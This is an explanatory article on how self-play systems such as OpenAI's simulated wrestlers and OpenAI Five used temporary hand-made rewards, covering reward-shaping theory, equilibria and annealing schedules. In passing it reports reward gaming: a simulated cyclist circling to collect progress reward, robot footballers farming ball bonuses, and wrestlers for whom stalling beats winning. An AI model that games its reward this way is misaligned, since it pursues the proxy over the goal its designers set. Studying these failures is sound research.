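# Temporary hand-made rewards in competitive self-play: how they were phased out and what they left behind

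## Why self-play could not start from winning and losing alone

In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against its current version, copies from earlier in training, or other programs that learn alongside it. In principle it can learn from wins and losses alone, because over many games it learns to favour whatever made it win. But the builders of several well-known systems found that a beginner learns very little from results, so they added rewards for things like standing upright, walking forward or collecting gold, and later withdrew some of these rewards or changed how they worked. The schedules for these changes are public, but it is harder to establish how the temporary rewards affected the finished agents.

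### Learning from reward

Self-play belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a learner, or agent, improves by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an observation of its surroundings, chooses an action and gets back a number, the reward. The rule it uses to choose actions is its policy. In the systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network that turns an observation into probabilities over the possible actions. Training adjusts the network's parameters to maximize the agent's average total reward per game.

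A reward counts for less the further off it is, because it is multiplied by a discount factor, γ (gamma), once for every step of delay. γ is usually a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value. By a common rule of thumb, the agent takes roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps into account, or 100 in this case, and this number is called its horizon. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine* (2026), a paper on engine control, offers one explanation for why a longer horizon makes learning harder. Each added step brings in another action that could be responsible when a reward arrives. Working out which earlier actions caused a later reward is called the credit assignment problem.

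OpenAI, the AI company that built the two best-documented systems of this kind (simulated wrestlers and penalty takers in 2017, a team of Dota 2 players in 2018 and 2019), trained both with Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO. PPO is a policy-gradient method. The agent plays a large batch of games, and for every action it took, the algorithm estimates an advantage A: how much better things turned out than the agent's own forecast at that moment. The algorithm then moves the network's parameters in the direction

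g = E[ A · ∇ log π(a | s) ],

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to action a in situation s. In words, actions with a positive advantage become more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of A. PPO adds a limit on how far a single update can move the policy.

The method can only reinforce actions the agent has taken, and it needs games to end differently. If every game ends the same way, the agent soon learns to predict the result, the advantages shrink to zero, and the formula gives no direction for changing the agent's play.

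### The attraction of a matched opponent

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers self-play in Go, chess, poker and video games, where it has produced strategies stronger than those of human experts. Much of its appeal is that the opponent is as strong as the learner and improves with it, which keeps the result uncertain. A chess player who loses every game to grandmasters, or wins every game against beginners, learns little from the score.

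Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, the paper on the wrestlers, called this a natural curriculum. At any level of skill, a world full of agents at that level is about the right difficulty. They made a related point about complexity: the rules of Go are very simple, yet good play is extremely complicated, because the difficulty comes from the other player. A designer can therefore write a plain little game and let the competitors make it hard. (Neither OpenAI system played only its newest self. Both also met older versions, as a safeguard against lopsided or narrow play.)

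All of this assumes agents that can already play a little. Two wrestlers who cannot stand up are also perfectly matched.

### What a beginner can learn from the result

A reward is sparse when it arrives only at rare events, such as the win or loss at the end of a game, and dense when it arrives at every step or at many events along the way. In the games that Bansal and colleagues designed, the winner receives +1000 and the loser −1000 at the end. One of the two bodies they used is a humanoid with 17 motorised joints, which starts with a random policy and so flails and falls over. In the game called Run to Goal, two agents start face to face and race to opposite ends, and if neither arrives, both receive −1000. Two flailing humanoids practically never arrive, so almost every game ends with the same result, and the policy gradient gives no indication of which actions were better.

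Sumo is only slightly better. An agent wins by knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of the ring. Any win by a humanoid that cannot stand comes from its opponent happening to fall first, so it would be hard to learn pushing from these wins.

In the penalty shootout, the kicker has to reach the ball, kick it hard enough to go through the goal, and beat a defender. Bansal and colleagues describe the chance of winning most of their games by random action as "minuscule". A kicker acting at random therefore receives −1000 for losing almost every game, and the defender wins even if it does nothing.

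Dota 2 poses a different difficulty. In this video game, two teams of five players, each controlling a "hero", try to destroy a building in the other team's base. Small computer-controlled units march on the enemy by themselves, so a game can presumably end with a winner even if the heroes just wander about. But it is hard to tell which decisions led to the win. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that the game runs at 30 frames a second for about 45 minutes and that the agent acts on every fourth frame, so it makes about 20,000 decisions for each result. The paper puts a chess game at about 80 moves and a game of Go at 150. At each step, a Dota 2 hero has between 8,000 and 80,000 actions to choose from, depending on the hero.

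Discounting makes the problem worse. Berner and colleagues express the horizon in game time as H = T/(1 − γ), where T is the 0.133 seconds that one decision covers. A typical horizon early in training was 180 seconds, which gives a γ of about 0.9993. In a game of 20,000 steps, that discounts a victory to less than a millionth of its value at the opening. An agent that learned from the result alone would have had almost no signal to learn from until near the end of the game. When the team tested an agent without the extra rewards, they lengthened the horizon to an hour, so that a victory kept a bit under half its value at the opening.

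In that test, the Dota 2 agent did learn from wins and losses alone, though far less efficiently than one with the full set of rewards, so "could not start" needs some qualification. OpenAI (2018) had already reported that training this way was about ten times slower in an earlier one-against-one version of the game. The obstacle looks close to absolute in simulated wrestling, where Bansal and colleagues write that extra rewards were crucial because agents otherwise never reached the competition reward, though they give no figures. In experiments on two-player fighting games in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), baseline algorithms also failed to learn good play from a reward of only +1 or −1.

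### Help that defeats the purpose

The obvious remedy is to reward the agent at every step for something it can already partly do, such as staying upright. Researchers call this reward shaping: adding rewards to the true objective to make learning easier. Dense rewards of this kind already existed for walking and standing in 2017, and Bansal and colleagues used them. They objected to writing dense rewards for competitive play itself, because nobody knows how to write a good one and because agents trained on one would learn a designer's idea of good wrestling instead of discovering through competition what wins. Engineered rewards, in their words, "defeat the purpose" of the exercise. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play*, a plain-language account of the same work, adds that behaviour trained on hand-designed tasks can become only as complex as the problems the designer manages to pose.

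The agents needed a designer's reward to start learning, but they had to stop receiving it to benefit from competition. Bansal and colleagues called this a "chicken-and-egg problem" and dealt with it by supplying a dense reward early in training and then phasing it out. The wrestlers received this reward, which the paper calls an exploration reward, for basics such as standing and moving in a useful direction. Its weight fell linearly to zero while the weight on the competition reward, given for the result, rose. This kind of gradual change to a training setting is called annealing. In a typical run, the dense reward played a part in only the first 10 to 15% of training.

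Temporary hand-made rewards are still in use. In *From Hitter to Player* (2026), a table-tennis system for humanoid robots, the self-play reward is +1 for winning a point and −1 for losing it, plus a bonus of 0.02 for landing the ball in the chosen region. That bonus shrinks to zero over the first 2,000 updates, but a separate 0.02 bonus for any legal return is not phased out.

Hand-made rewards were not the only way to get learning started, even in 2017. Another way is to leave the reward alone and make the first games easier. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, did this for an online strategy game in which each player hunts for the other's base, the "general", on a partly hidden map. A random policy rarely finds the base on a full-size map, so they began with the two generals 2 to 6 cells apart. Each time the agent could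 win 60% of its games against a random opponent, they moved the generals further apart, reaching 17 to 28 cells over five stages. The only reward was the result of the game. The finished agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Generals.io is a much simpler game than Dota 2, and shortening the distance suits it well. There is no equally obvious way to make winning easier for a humanoid that cannot stand.

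"Phasing out" a hand-made reward can mean lowering its weight, sharing one player's reward among teammates, or raising the discount factor γ so that rewards further ahead count for more. Only lowering the weight to zero removes the reward. Sharing and a longer horizon keep every hand-made reward but change what it encourages. Once a team shares all its rewards equally, a hero gains as much from a teammate's gold as from its own, and with a longer horizon, a tower that falls in five minutes counts for more relative to gold available now. The wrestlers' schedule lowered the weight. OpenAI's Dota 2 schedule changed the sharing, through a setting called team spirit, and lengthened the horizon, but kept the rewards for gold, kills and towers until the end.

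### The two systems

Trapit Bansal, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, did the wrestling work as an intern at OpenAI, with Jakub Pachocki, Szymon Sidor, Ilya Sutskever and Igor Mordatch. They built four one-against-one games in a physics simulator: the race, a variant in which one agent blocks the other, sumo, and the penalty shootout. The agents controlled either the humanoid or a four-legged "ant". The work drew attention because the agents learned so much that no reward term described. Blockers learned to raise a hand and runners to duck under it, and kickers moved quickly from side to side to fool the defender. A sumo wrestler even stayed upright in a simulated wind it had not encountered in training.

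OpenAI Five was a far bigger project. It ran from June 30, 2018 to April 22, 2019 and trained five copies of one network, one for each hero on a team. On April 13, 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none, the first time an AI system had defeated an esport's world champions. It then played the public for four days and won 99.4% of 7,257 games, although the human side abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. It played a restricted version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes, and hand-written scripts bought its items. Later in 2019 OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch in about two months on a simplified schedule. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

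To follow progress between matches, the team rated its Dota 2 agents with TrueSkill, a system that infers skill from results. On their scale, 0 is random play, and a side rated about 8.3 points higher than its opponent wins roughly 80% of the time. A hand-written script that could beat beginners rated around 105, and the version of the agent that beat OG rated 254.

Ratings like these measure how well an agent plays but reveal little about how it came to play that way. By the time they were filmed, the wrestlers had spent most of their training rewarded only for the result of the match, and their builders credited competition for nearly everything they did. The Dota 2 agents received hand-made rewards throughout training, and Berner and colleagues thought these had probably influenced their style of play. In both cases, it is unclear how much of the finished agents' play still came from the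 rewards their builders gave them at the start.

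## What theory predicts when an added reward is kept or removed

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed that an added reward can stay in place forever without changing the best play if the reward for moving from one situation to another equals the change in some score of the situation. The theorem concerns one learner and a reward that never changes. Other researchers have since extended it to games with several learners and to rewards that change during training. None of these results covers an arbitrary bonus that fades on a fixed timetable while agents play each other, which is the wrestlers' case. Predictions for that case can only be reasoned from the proved results and from how the training works.

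### Paying only for changes in a score

Attach a number Φ(s) (phi) to every state s of the game, where a state is a full description of the game at one moment. For a wrestler, Φ might be the height of its torso. Ng and colleagues called such a score a potential, and the method has the name potential-based shaping. For a step from state s to state s′, the agent receives the true reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

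where γ is the agent's own discount factor. Take a game of three steps, through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The discounted total of the added reward is

F(s₀, s₁) + γF(s₁, s₂) + γ²F(s₂, s₃)

= [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

= γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

= γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The score of each intermediate state is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so it cancels out. Over a game of T steps, the added reward totals γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), the score of the starting state. If every final state has a score of zero, the first term is also zero, so the added reward shifts every policy's total by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

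If final states have other scores, the agent keeps a payment that depends on how and when the game ended. A wrestler with torso height as its potential would earn something for being upright at the final whistle, win or lose. Even a constant final score c distorts play: γᵀc is larger when T is small, so a positive c rewards ending the game early and a negative c rewards dragging it out. According to Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of rewards that change during training, Grześ showed in 2017 that breaking this condition changes the policy on which a learner settles. (In a game that never ends, the leftover term shrinks to nothing by itself, provided that γ is below 1 and the scores have a limit.)

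If a fallen wrestler has a potential of 0 and a standing one has a potential of 10, with γ = 0.99, then standing up gives an added reward of 0.99 × 10 − 0 = 9.9. Falling down again on the next step gives −10, which is discounted to −9.9. The two rewards cancel, so the agent gains nothing from them by repeatedly standing up and falling down.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of added reward may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. As Bahrpeyma points out, other bonuses can still be harmless in a particular game, but only the potential-based form is safe whatever the rules of the game.

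None of this shows whether shaping helps. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no extra reward but starts with the potentials as its estimates of each state's value. The proof does not automatically carry over to neural networks, where seemingly irrelevant details can matter. Bahrpeyma cites a 2025 experiment by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to every potential, which makes no difference in theory, measurably improved shaping.

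### Paying a bonus at every step

If the wrestler receives a bonus b for every step on which it is upright, the bonuses do not cancel out. After n upright steps, their discounted total is b(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). With b = 1 and γ = 0.99, this approaches 100 as n grows.

Suppose the wrestler can force a certain win at step k, worth W, or stay on its feet indefinitely in a match without a time limit. Winning yields b(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) + γᵏW, and standing around yields b/(1 − γ). The difference is

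γᵏ · [W − b/(1 − γ)].

The agent should win only if W is greater than b/(1 − γ), or 100 in this case, no matter how soon the win is available. Bansal and colleagues used a win worth 1000, which is well above this threshold. But with γ = 0.999 the threshold rises to 1000, because the same bonus adds up to ten times as much over the longer horizon.

In the best-known real case, reported by Randløv and Alstrøm in 1998, an agent on a simulated bicycle received extra reward for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward repeatedly. Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same trap for a robot footballer whose bonuses for getting the ball add up until they outweigh the reward for scoring. If the added reward is based on a potential function, such loops earn nothing extra.

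A designer can leave a potential-based reward in place because it does not change which policies are best. To recover the original objective after using a per-step bonus, the designer has to lower its weight to zero, or at least to a level too small to matter.

### Several learners at once

A game usually has no single best policy, because each player's best policy depends on how the others play. The standard solution is instead a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, and Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that potential-based shaping does not change a game's Nash equilibria.

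The proof uses the cancelling sum. If all players but one keep their policies fixed, the remaining player faces an ordinary one-player problem, and shaping lowers the total reward of each of its policies by the same Φ(s₀). It can therefore gain by switching policy with shaping exactly when it could without shaping. The same is true of every other player. Each player may have its own potential, or none. Lu and colleagues add the converse, that for any other form of bonus there may be a game in which shaping creates a false equilibrium.

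The result has conditions. The potential must depend on the state and not on the action, final states must score zero, and the γ in the formula must match the γ in the agent's learning rule, which is worth remembering for OpenAI Five, whose γ rose during training. The rules of the game and the true reward must stay the same. The 2011 proof also assumed that the potential never changes, but Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, removed that condition. The potential may change at any time, even at random, if each step uses the scores that applied when the agent was in each state:

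F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t and t′ are the times of arrival in s and s′. Each score still appears twice with the same value, so the sum still cancels. It follows that a designer can fade out a potential-based reward without disturbing the equilibria at any point. The fading weight w has to multiply the score, so that a step pays γw′Φ(s′) − wΦ(s), where w′ is the weight on arrival. If the weight changes only between games, this happens by itself.

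These proofs establish which equilibria exist but not which one the learners reach, so an early reward can have a lasting effect on the outcome even if it has the safe form. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in 2011 on a small game for two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky branch, where both agents then pick one of two actions. If they pick the same action they receive 10, and if not they lose 10. Taking the safe branch is an equilibrium, and so is matching on either action. The agents learned separately for 100,000 rounds, and the experimenters repeated this 100 times for each kind of reward.

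Without shaping, the agents ended up matching 72% of the time. A potential that favoured matching raised this to 100%. A potential that favoured the mismatch lowered it to 0%, but the agents settled on the safe branch and never on the mismatch, which is not an equilibrium. Another group received bonuses outside the potential form, including 10 for entering the risky branch and 30 for the mismatch itself. These agents learned to mismatch, which now earned 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, while matching earned 10 + 10 = 20.

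In 2012 experiments, Devlin and Kudenko gave agents random potentials that never stopped changing. A single agent in a maze took longer to learn but still found the shortest route, of 41 steps. In a version of the two-agent game with a safe payoff of 5, unshaped agents learned to match actions less than 10% of the time, and agents with random potentials did so more often. Devlin and Kudenko argue that altered exploration doesn't change the final policy of a single learner that meets the standard conditions for convergence, but can permanently change the final policies of several agents learning together. Of the proved results, this comes closest to addressing lasting effects, but it concerns agents that keep a table of values for a handful of states.

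### Results on bonuses that fade

*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) gives formal results on fading bonuses for single learners. It studies an algorithm that adds an exploration bonus to the reward. The bonus for action a in state s is roughly proportional to Ṽ(s)/√N(s, a), where Ṽ is the designer's rough guess at how good a state is and N counts how often the agent has tried that action there. The bonus therefore starts larger in states with a higher Ṽ and shrinks as the agent repeats the action. The algorithm also uses Ṽ to cap its own estimates, which lets it rule out whole regions early.

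Regret is the agent's total shortfall against optimal play over T games. If the true value of a state is never more than β times the guessed value, the leading term of the bound on regret grows with √T and with the square root of the number of states that the guess could not rule out. The average shortfall per game therefore goes to zero, so the guess speeds up learning without spoiling the final policy. In a simulated maze with corridors on both sides of the start and a goal on one side, the guess steered the agent away from the side without the goal. Very poor guesses slowed learning.

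Bahrpeyma describes a 2025 proof by Lidayan and colleagues for bonuses derived from a potential over the agent's whole history. If that potential has an upper limit and only rises during training, the agent eventually gets arbitrarily close to optimal.

Gupta and colleagues' bonus fades for each action as the agent gathers evidence about it, so a rarely tried action keeps its bonus. The wrestlers' bonus instead fades on a fixed schedule for all actions together, whether or not the agent has learned what it needed. The guarantee also covers only a single agent with a table of states, so it does not apply to several agents learning with networks.

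### What can outlast a reward

Once the weight on the early reward is zero, the agent trains only on the true objective. The early reward can then affect training only through what the earlier training left behind: the agent's policy, how much that policy still explores, the stored copies it plays against, and its estimates of future reward. Bookkeeping such as the optimizer's running averages also carries over, but new data soon replace it. This list follows from how the training loop works, and no theorem gives the size of each effect.

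The most obvious way a removed reward can still affect play is through the policy. Policy-gradient methods improve play through small changes to what the agent already does. If the early reward led the agent to a style that no small change improves, the agent will keep that style, even if a very different one would win more.

How easily the agent finds tactics outside that style depends on exploration. The early reward may have pushed the probability of some actions close to zero, so the agent hardly ever tries them. The problem is worse for plans that need many unusual choices in a row. If a new tactic takes ten consecutive choices, each with a 10% probability under the current policy, the agent finds it on average once in ten billion attempts.

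In both OpenAI systems, copies of the agent from the dense-reward phase could remain in the pool of past opponents long after the reward was gone. How long they stay depends on how training samples opponents. If the dense phase took up the first tenth of training and training draws evenly from all past versions, a tenth of the past opponents at the end still come from that phase. If training draws only from the most recent half, the dense-phase copies drop out early. While they remain, the agent spends part of its practice learning to beat players with the old habits.

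The value estimate should be the shortest-lived of these influences. An estimate learned under the old reward includes bonuses that the agent no longer receives. With the upright bonus from above, it could be too high by as much as 100. If the designer removed the bonus all at once, good and bad actions alike would seem worse than expected until the estimates adjusted. Fading it out evenly over 500 updates limits the new error to about 0.2 per update, which is a good reason to anneal. Bahrpeyma describes the changing reward as a moving target for the network and notes that the theorems on optimal policies do not cover the resulting learning behaviour. Any damage to the policy while the estimates are wrong could last longer than the errors themselves.

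### Why the kind of game matters

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side gains exactly what the other loses, all equilibria have the same value, as Lu and colleagues note. The proof takes a few lines. Let u(x, y) be the first player's expected result when it plays x and its opponent plays y, and suppose that (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria. Then

u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y), because x is a best reply to y, and

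u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′), because y′ is the reply that hurts x′ most.

So the first equilibrium is worth at least as much as the second. Exchanging the two gives the opposite inequality, so they are worth the same. If training in such a game ends in an equilibrium, an early reward may have influenced the agent's style and how heavily it beats weak opponents, but it cannot have worsened the agent's result against perfect play. However, nothing guarantees that neural networks reach an equilibrium in simulated wrestling.

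A penalty for draws takes a game out of this class because both agents can then lose, as in Run to Goal. In a simplified version of that game, each agent either runs or blocks, and a blocker always stops a runner. If both run, each wins half the time and averages 0. If both block, each receives −1000, but neither gains by switching to running alone, because the other still stops it. Both agents blocking is therefore also an equilibrium, and much worse than both running. Two agents that had learned to grapple from an early reward might stay in this equilibrium, because every game would end the same way.

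Teams have a similar problem even when the match is zero-sum. The result about equal values would apply if a single controller chose the moves of all five Dota 2 heroes, because it could compare whole team strategies. A hero that adjusts its own play while its teammates keep theirs fixed cannot make that comparison.

Consider two teammates who face an opponent that never changes. Each can group up or spread out, and the team wins at these hypothetical rates:

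| | Teammate groups up | Teammate spreads out |
|---|---|---|
| **Player groups up** | 55% | 40% |
| **Player spreads out** | 40% | 65% |

The players are in equilibrium when both group up or both spread out, because a player who switches alone lowers the team's win rate to 40%. If the teammate groups up with probability p, a player wins 0.40 + 0.15p of games by grouping up and 0.65 − 0.25p by spreading out. These are equal at p = 0.625, so grouping up is better above that value and spreading out is better below it.

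Suppose both agents start undecided, each grouping up with probability p = 0.5. Grouping up then wins 47.5% of the time and spreading out 52.5%, so the pair drifts towards spreading out and reaches a 65% win rate. An early reward for staying close to a teammate, worth more than 5 percentage points of win rate, makes the pair drift towards grouping up instead. If the designer removes the reward once p has passed 0.625, the pair continues to p = 1 and stays at 55%. Training on the true objective alone won't bring it back to spreading out, so the ten-point loss is permanent. If the designer removes the reward earlier, the pair turns round and learns to spread out, and the reward has no lasting effect.

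Occasional experiments are not enough to get the pair to switch to spreading out. If each player spreads out 5% of the time, a player wins about 41% of the games in which it spreads out and 54% of those in which it groups up, so it learns to group up. Making both players copies of one network, as the heroes of OpenAI Five were, doesn't help either. If each player groups up with probability p, the team's win rate is 0.55p² + 0.80p(1 − p) + 0.65(1 − p)², which is lowest at p = 0.625. A policy that starts above that point and improves in small steps therefore ends up always grouping up and winning 55% of games.

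Something has to move both players at once, such as a cue that both can see or a procedure that compares whole teams and keeps the better one. A learning opponent could also do this by finding a way to hold a grouped-up pair below 40%. Grouping up would then stop being an equilibrium, and the pair would begin to spread out. In self-play, however, the opponent is usually another pair with the same training history.

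## How the simulated wrestlers and penalty takers were rewarded

The reward that Bansal and colleagues used to get their agents started is not potential-based, because most of its terms reward an agent at every step for being upright or in a good position. They published the formula, terms and timetable in enough detail to estimate how much reward a match offered a wrestler at each stage. In sumo, standing still could bring more reward than a guaranteed early win for about the first two fifths of the timetable.

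### The reward for the result

All four games start from the same +1000 for winning and −1000 for losing, but each adds its own rules. In sumo, both wrestlers get −1000 for a draw, the same as for a loss at that moment. In RoboSumo, a related wrestling game for multi-legged robots, a draw is penalized half as much as a loss, with −1000 for a draw and −2000 for a loss, according to *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (2017).

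*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), which trained new opponents against the released agents, reports that the original sumo game also declared a tie if a wrestler fell before its opponent had touched it. Two beginners that fell over on their own therefore both got −1000, and a wrestler could not gain from the other's fall unless the two had made contact.

You Shall Not Pass is the race with one runner replaced by a blocker. The runner gets +1000 for reaching its goal and −1000 for failing. The blocker gets −1000 if the runner reaches the goal, +1000 if it stops the runner and is standing at the end, and 0 if it stops the runner but is lying on the ground.

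In Kick and Defend, the penalty shootout, the goal is 6 units wide and the defender has to stay within 3 units of it. If the defender leaves that area, the game ends and it gets −1000. Otherwise the successful side gets +1000 and the other −1000. A successful defender gets another 500 if it touched the ball and 500 if it is still standing at the end, for a maximum of 2000.

### The exploration reward, term by term

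Bansal and colleagues built the exploration reward from existing rewards for teaching simulated bodies to walk. The Farama Foundation, in its documentation of the current version of the humanoid task, describes the goal as walking forward as fast as possible without falling over. The reward for that task has three parts at each step:

- v, the body's forward speed.
- u, a bonus for being upright. In the original walking task, this was +5 while the centre of the body was between 1.0 and 2.0 units high, and 0 otherwise.
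- e, a cost for effort and impacts, equal to 0.1‖a‖² + 0.0000005‖F‖². Here a is the list of forces that the agent applies at its joints, and F is the list of contact forces on its body, each clipped to lie between −1 and 1.

For the competitive games, Bansal and colleagues changed the bonus to +5 at any height of 1.0 or more and −5 below that. This doubled the gap between standing and lying down, from 5 points a step to 10. They then added distances that suited each game:

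| Game | Player | Exploration reward at each step (humanoid) |
|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal | Both | v + u − e − distance to own goal |
| You Shall Not Pass | Runner | v + u − e − distance to own goal |
| You Shall Not Pass | Blocker | u − e + runner's distance to its goal |
| Sumo | Both | u − e − distance from the centre of the ring |
| Kick and Defend | Kicker | v + u − e − distance to the ball − ball's distance to the goal |
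| Kick and Defend | Defender | u − e + ball's distance to the goal |

Distances to a goal counted only along the length of the field. The defender got the positive part of u only while it was in front of the goal area. In the race and in sumo, the four-legged ant had the same formulas, but with +1 or −1 for its height, a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.1 on effort, and a weight of 0.0005 on impacts. Vigorous movement therefore offset more of an ant's standing bonus than of a humanoid's.

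Bansal and colleagues did not tune the weights on these terms, most of which fit the stated purpose of teaching basic motor skills. The speed term is the closest to a potential-based reward, because speed summed over a match is roughly the net distance run forward, so an agent that runs back loses most of what it gained. The standing bonus and the distance terms do not cancel out in this way.

Two of the games also have reward terms that depend on the contest itself. At every step, the blocker earns more the further the runner is from its goal, and the runner loses the same amount. Likewise, the defender earns more the further the ball is from the goal, and the kicker loses the same amount. These terms reward some of what wins the game, but only crudely. The kicker also loses points for being far from the ball, so a hard shot that sends the ball towards the goal increases that penalty, while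 walking the ball there does not.

In sumo, no reward term involves the opponent. Both wrestlers earn the most reward at the centre of the ring, and they cannot both stand there, so the distance term gives them some reason to jostle. RoboSumo, by contrast, rewarded agents for moving towards the opponent and for exerting force on its body, and penalised them more the closer the opponent was to the centre. Agents also kept access to this shaped reward after training, when they faced new opponents and could continue learning from them.

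### The timetable

At step t of a match that ends at step T, the agent receives

r_t = α_t · s_t + (1 − α_t) · [t = T] · R,

where s_t is the exploration reward, R is the competition reward, and [t = T] is 1 at the last step and 0 at every other step. The weight α starts at 1 and falls in a straight line to 0. At the very start, then, winning pays nothing at all. Halfway down the line, both rewards have half their full weight, and from the end of the line onwards only the result counts.

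In Bansal and colleagues' training runs, α falls linearly to 0 over 500 iterations in sumo, Run to Goal and You Shall Not Pass, and over 1,000 in Kick and Defend. Each iteration collects 409,600 samples of play and updates the policy on them, so α reaches 0 after about 205 million samples in the first three games and about 410 million in Kick and Defend. If no match lasts longer than 500 steps, an iteration contains at least 819 matches, so α hardly changes within a single match.

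Bansal and colleagues report that the dense phase took up 10 to 15% of a typical run. If it lasted 500 iterations, a typical run lasted roughly 3,300 to 5,000. Some runs were probably longer. To test different ways of choosing opponents, they compared sumo agents at 30 points, 100 iterations apart, after an initial 3,000. Those runs must have lasted about 6,000 iterations, so the dense phase took up about 8% of them.

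The agents that OpenAI released seem to have trained for less time. Gleave and colleagues report that they trained for 680 to 1,360 million steps. The 205 million samples of the shorter schedule are 15 to 30% of those totals, and the 410 million of Kick and Defend are at least 30%. The mismatch may come from how samples are counted. If the 409,600 samples include both players' experience of the same steps, the shares halve to 8 to 15% for the shorter schedule and 15 to 30% for the longer one. On either count, the share of training that the penalty takers spent with the exploration reward was probably larger than the headline figure.

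Bansal and colleagues did not use an entropy bonus, a common addition to the training objective that rewards a policy for staying random, so the exploration reward was the main way to get agents to try useful things. They also estimated each action's advantage from complete matches rather than short stretches, because the competition reward comes only at the end of a match.

Besides changing the reward weights, Bansal and colleagues gradually increased the random variation in starting positions, ball position and sumo ring size from match to match. Kickers did not learn to kick when the positions of the ball and the agents varied widely from the start, and they learned to kick only from one spot when those positions did not vary at all. The pool of opponents also changed during training. In humanoid sumo, the best results came from drawing opponents at random from the newer half of all past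 versions. Under that rule, wrestlers from the dense phase are no longer in the pool after iteration 1,000.

### What a sumo match was worth

Bansal and colleagues do not calculate how strongly the exploration reward competed with winning, but their settings allow a rough estimate. They used γ = 0.995, and a humanoid earned 5 points for each step on its feet. The estimate also needs a time limit. They state a maximum of 500 steps only for a separate test in which they exposed a sumo agent to simulated wind. RoboSumo has the same limit, according to its own paper and to *Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems* (2018), which also used the game, so 500 is a reasonable assumption for their sumo matches too.

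Suppose that a humanoid can either keep its balance for all 500 steps and take the draw, or attack, in which case the match ends in a win or a loss at step 100. Ignore every dense term except the standing bonus. After n steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

5(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) = 1000(1 − γⁿ).

With γ¹⁰⁰ = 0.6058 and γ⁵⁰⁰ = 0.0816, and with both rewards at full weight, the three outcomes are worth:

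- Draw: 918.4 − 81.6 ≈ 837
- Win: 394.2 + 605.8 = 1000
- Loss: 394.2 − 605.8 ≈ −212

An attack that succeeds with probability p is worth 1000p − 212(1 − p), which exceeds 837 only if p is above about 87%. The two rewards never both have full weight on the timetable, but a comparison group received both at full weight throughout training, and those agents lost to the annealed ones by a clear margin.

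The reward for winning is 1000, which is also what the standing bonus would be worth if collected forever, since 5/(1 − 0.995) = 1000. With any smaller prize, standing forever would be worth more than winning. Bansal and colleagues give no sign that they intended this match. The bonus was designed for walking, and at this discount factor its total happens to equal the prize.

On the actual timetable, the balance changes as α falls:

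| Weights | Draw at step 500 | Win at step 100 | Loss at step 100 | Attack pays if the chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.9 | 818 | 415 | 294 | never |
| α = 0.5 | 418 | 500 | −106 | 87% |
| α = 0.1 | 18 | 585 | −506 | 48% |
| α = 0 (result only) | −82 | 606 | −606 | 43% |

Setting the value of the draw equal to the value of the attack gives a short formula for the last column. If an attack settles the match at step k and the limit is T, it pays when

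p > (1 − γ^(T−k)) / (2(1 − α)).

With k = 100 and T = 500, the right-hand side is 0.433/(1 − α). It falls below 1 when α drops under 0.567, around iteration 216 of 500. Until then, even a guaranteed win at step 100 is worth less than a draw. Self-play tends to produce even matches, and with a 50% chance of winning, a draw remains the better choice until about iteration 433.

Some of the simplifications behind these figures matter more than others. In the current walking task, each of the humanoid's 17 joint forces lies between −0.4 and 0.4. If the wrestlers had the same range, their effort penalty was at most 0.27 points a step, which is small next to the standing bonus of 5. Distance from the centre matters more, because a wrestler standing one unit away nets about 4 points a step, which lowers the full-weight threshold from 87% to 78%. If the limit were 1,000 steps, the threshold would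 be 99% at full weight and 49% for the result alone. For an ant, whose standing bonus is only 1, the full-weight threshold is 52%, so the dense reward distorted its choice far less.

The bigger simplification is considering only two plans. A wrestler can also stay on its feet, collect the bonus and attack just before time runs out. The agents observed the time remaining, so a policy could learn to do this. An attack at step 490 needs only a 5% chance of success to be worthwhile when α = 0.5, and a 24% chance when α = 0.9. The exploration reward therefore mainly discourages early attacks. When the two rewards have equal weight, any attack that might fail is worth more the later it comes.

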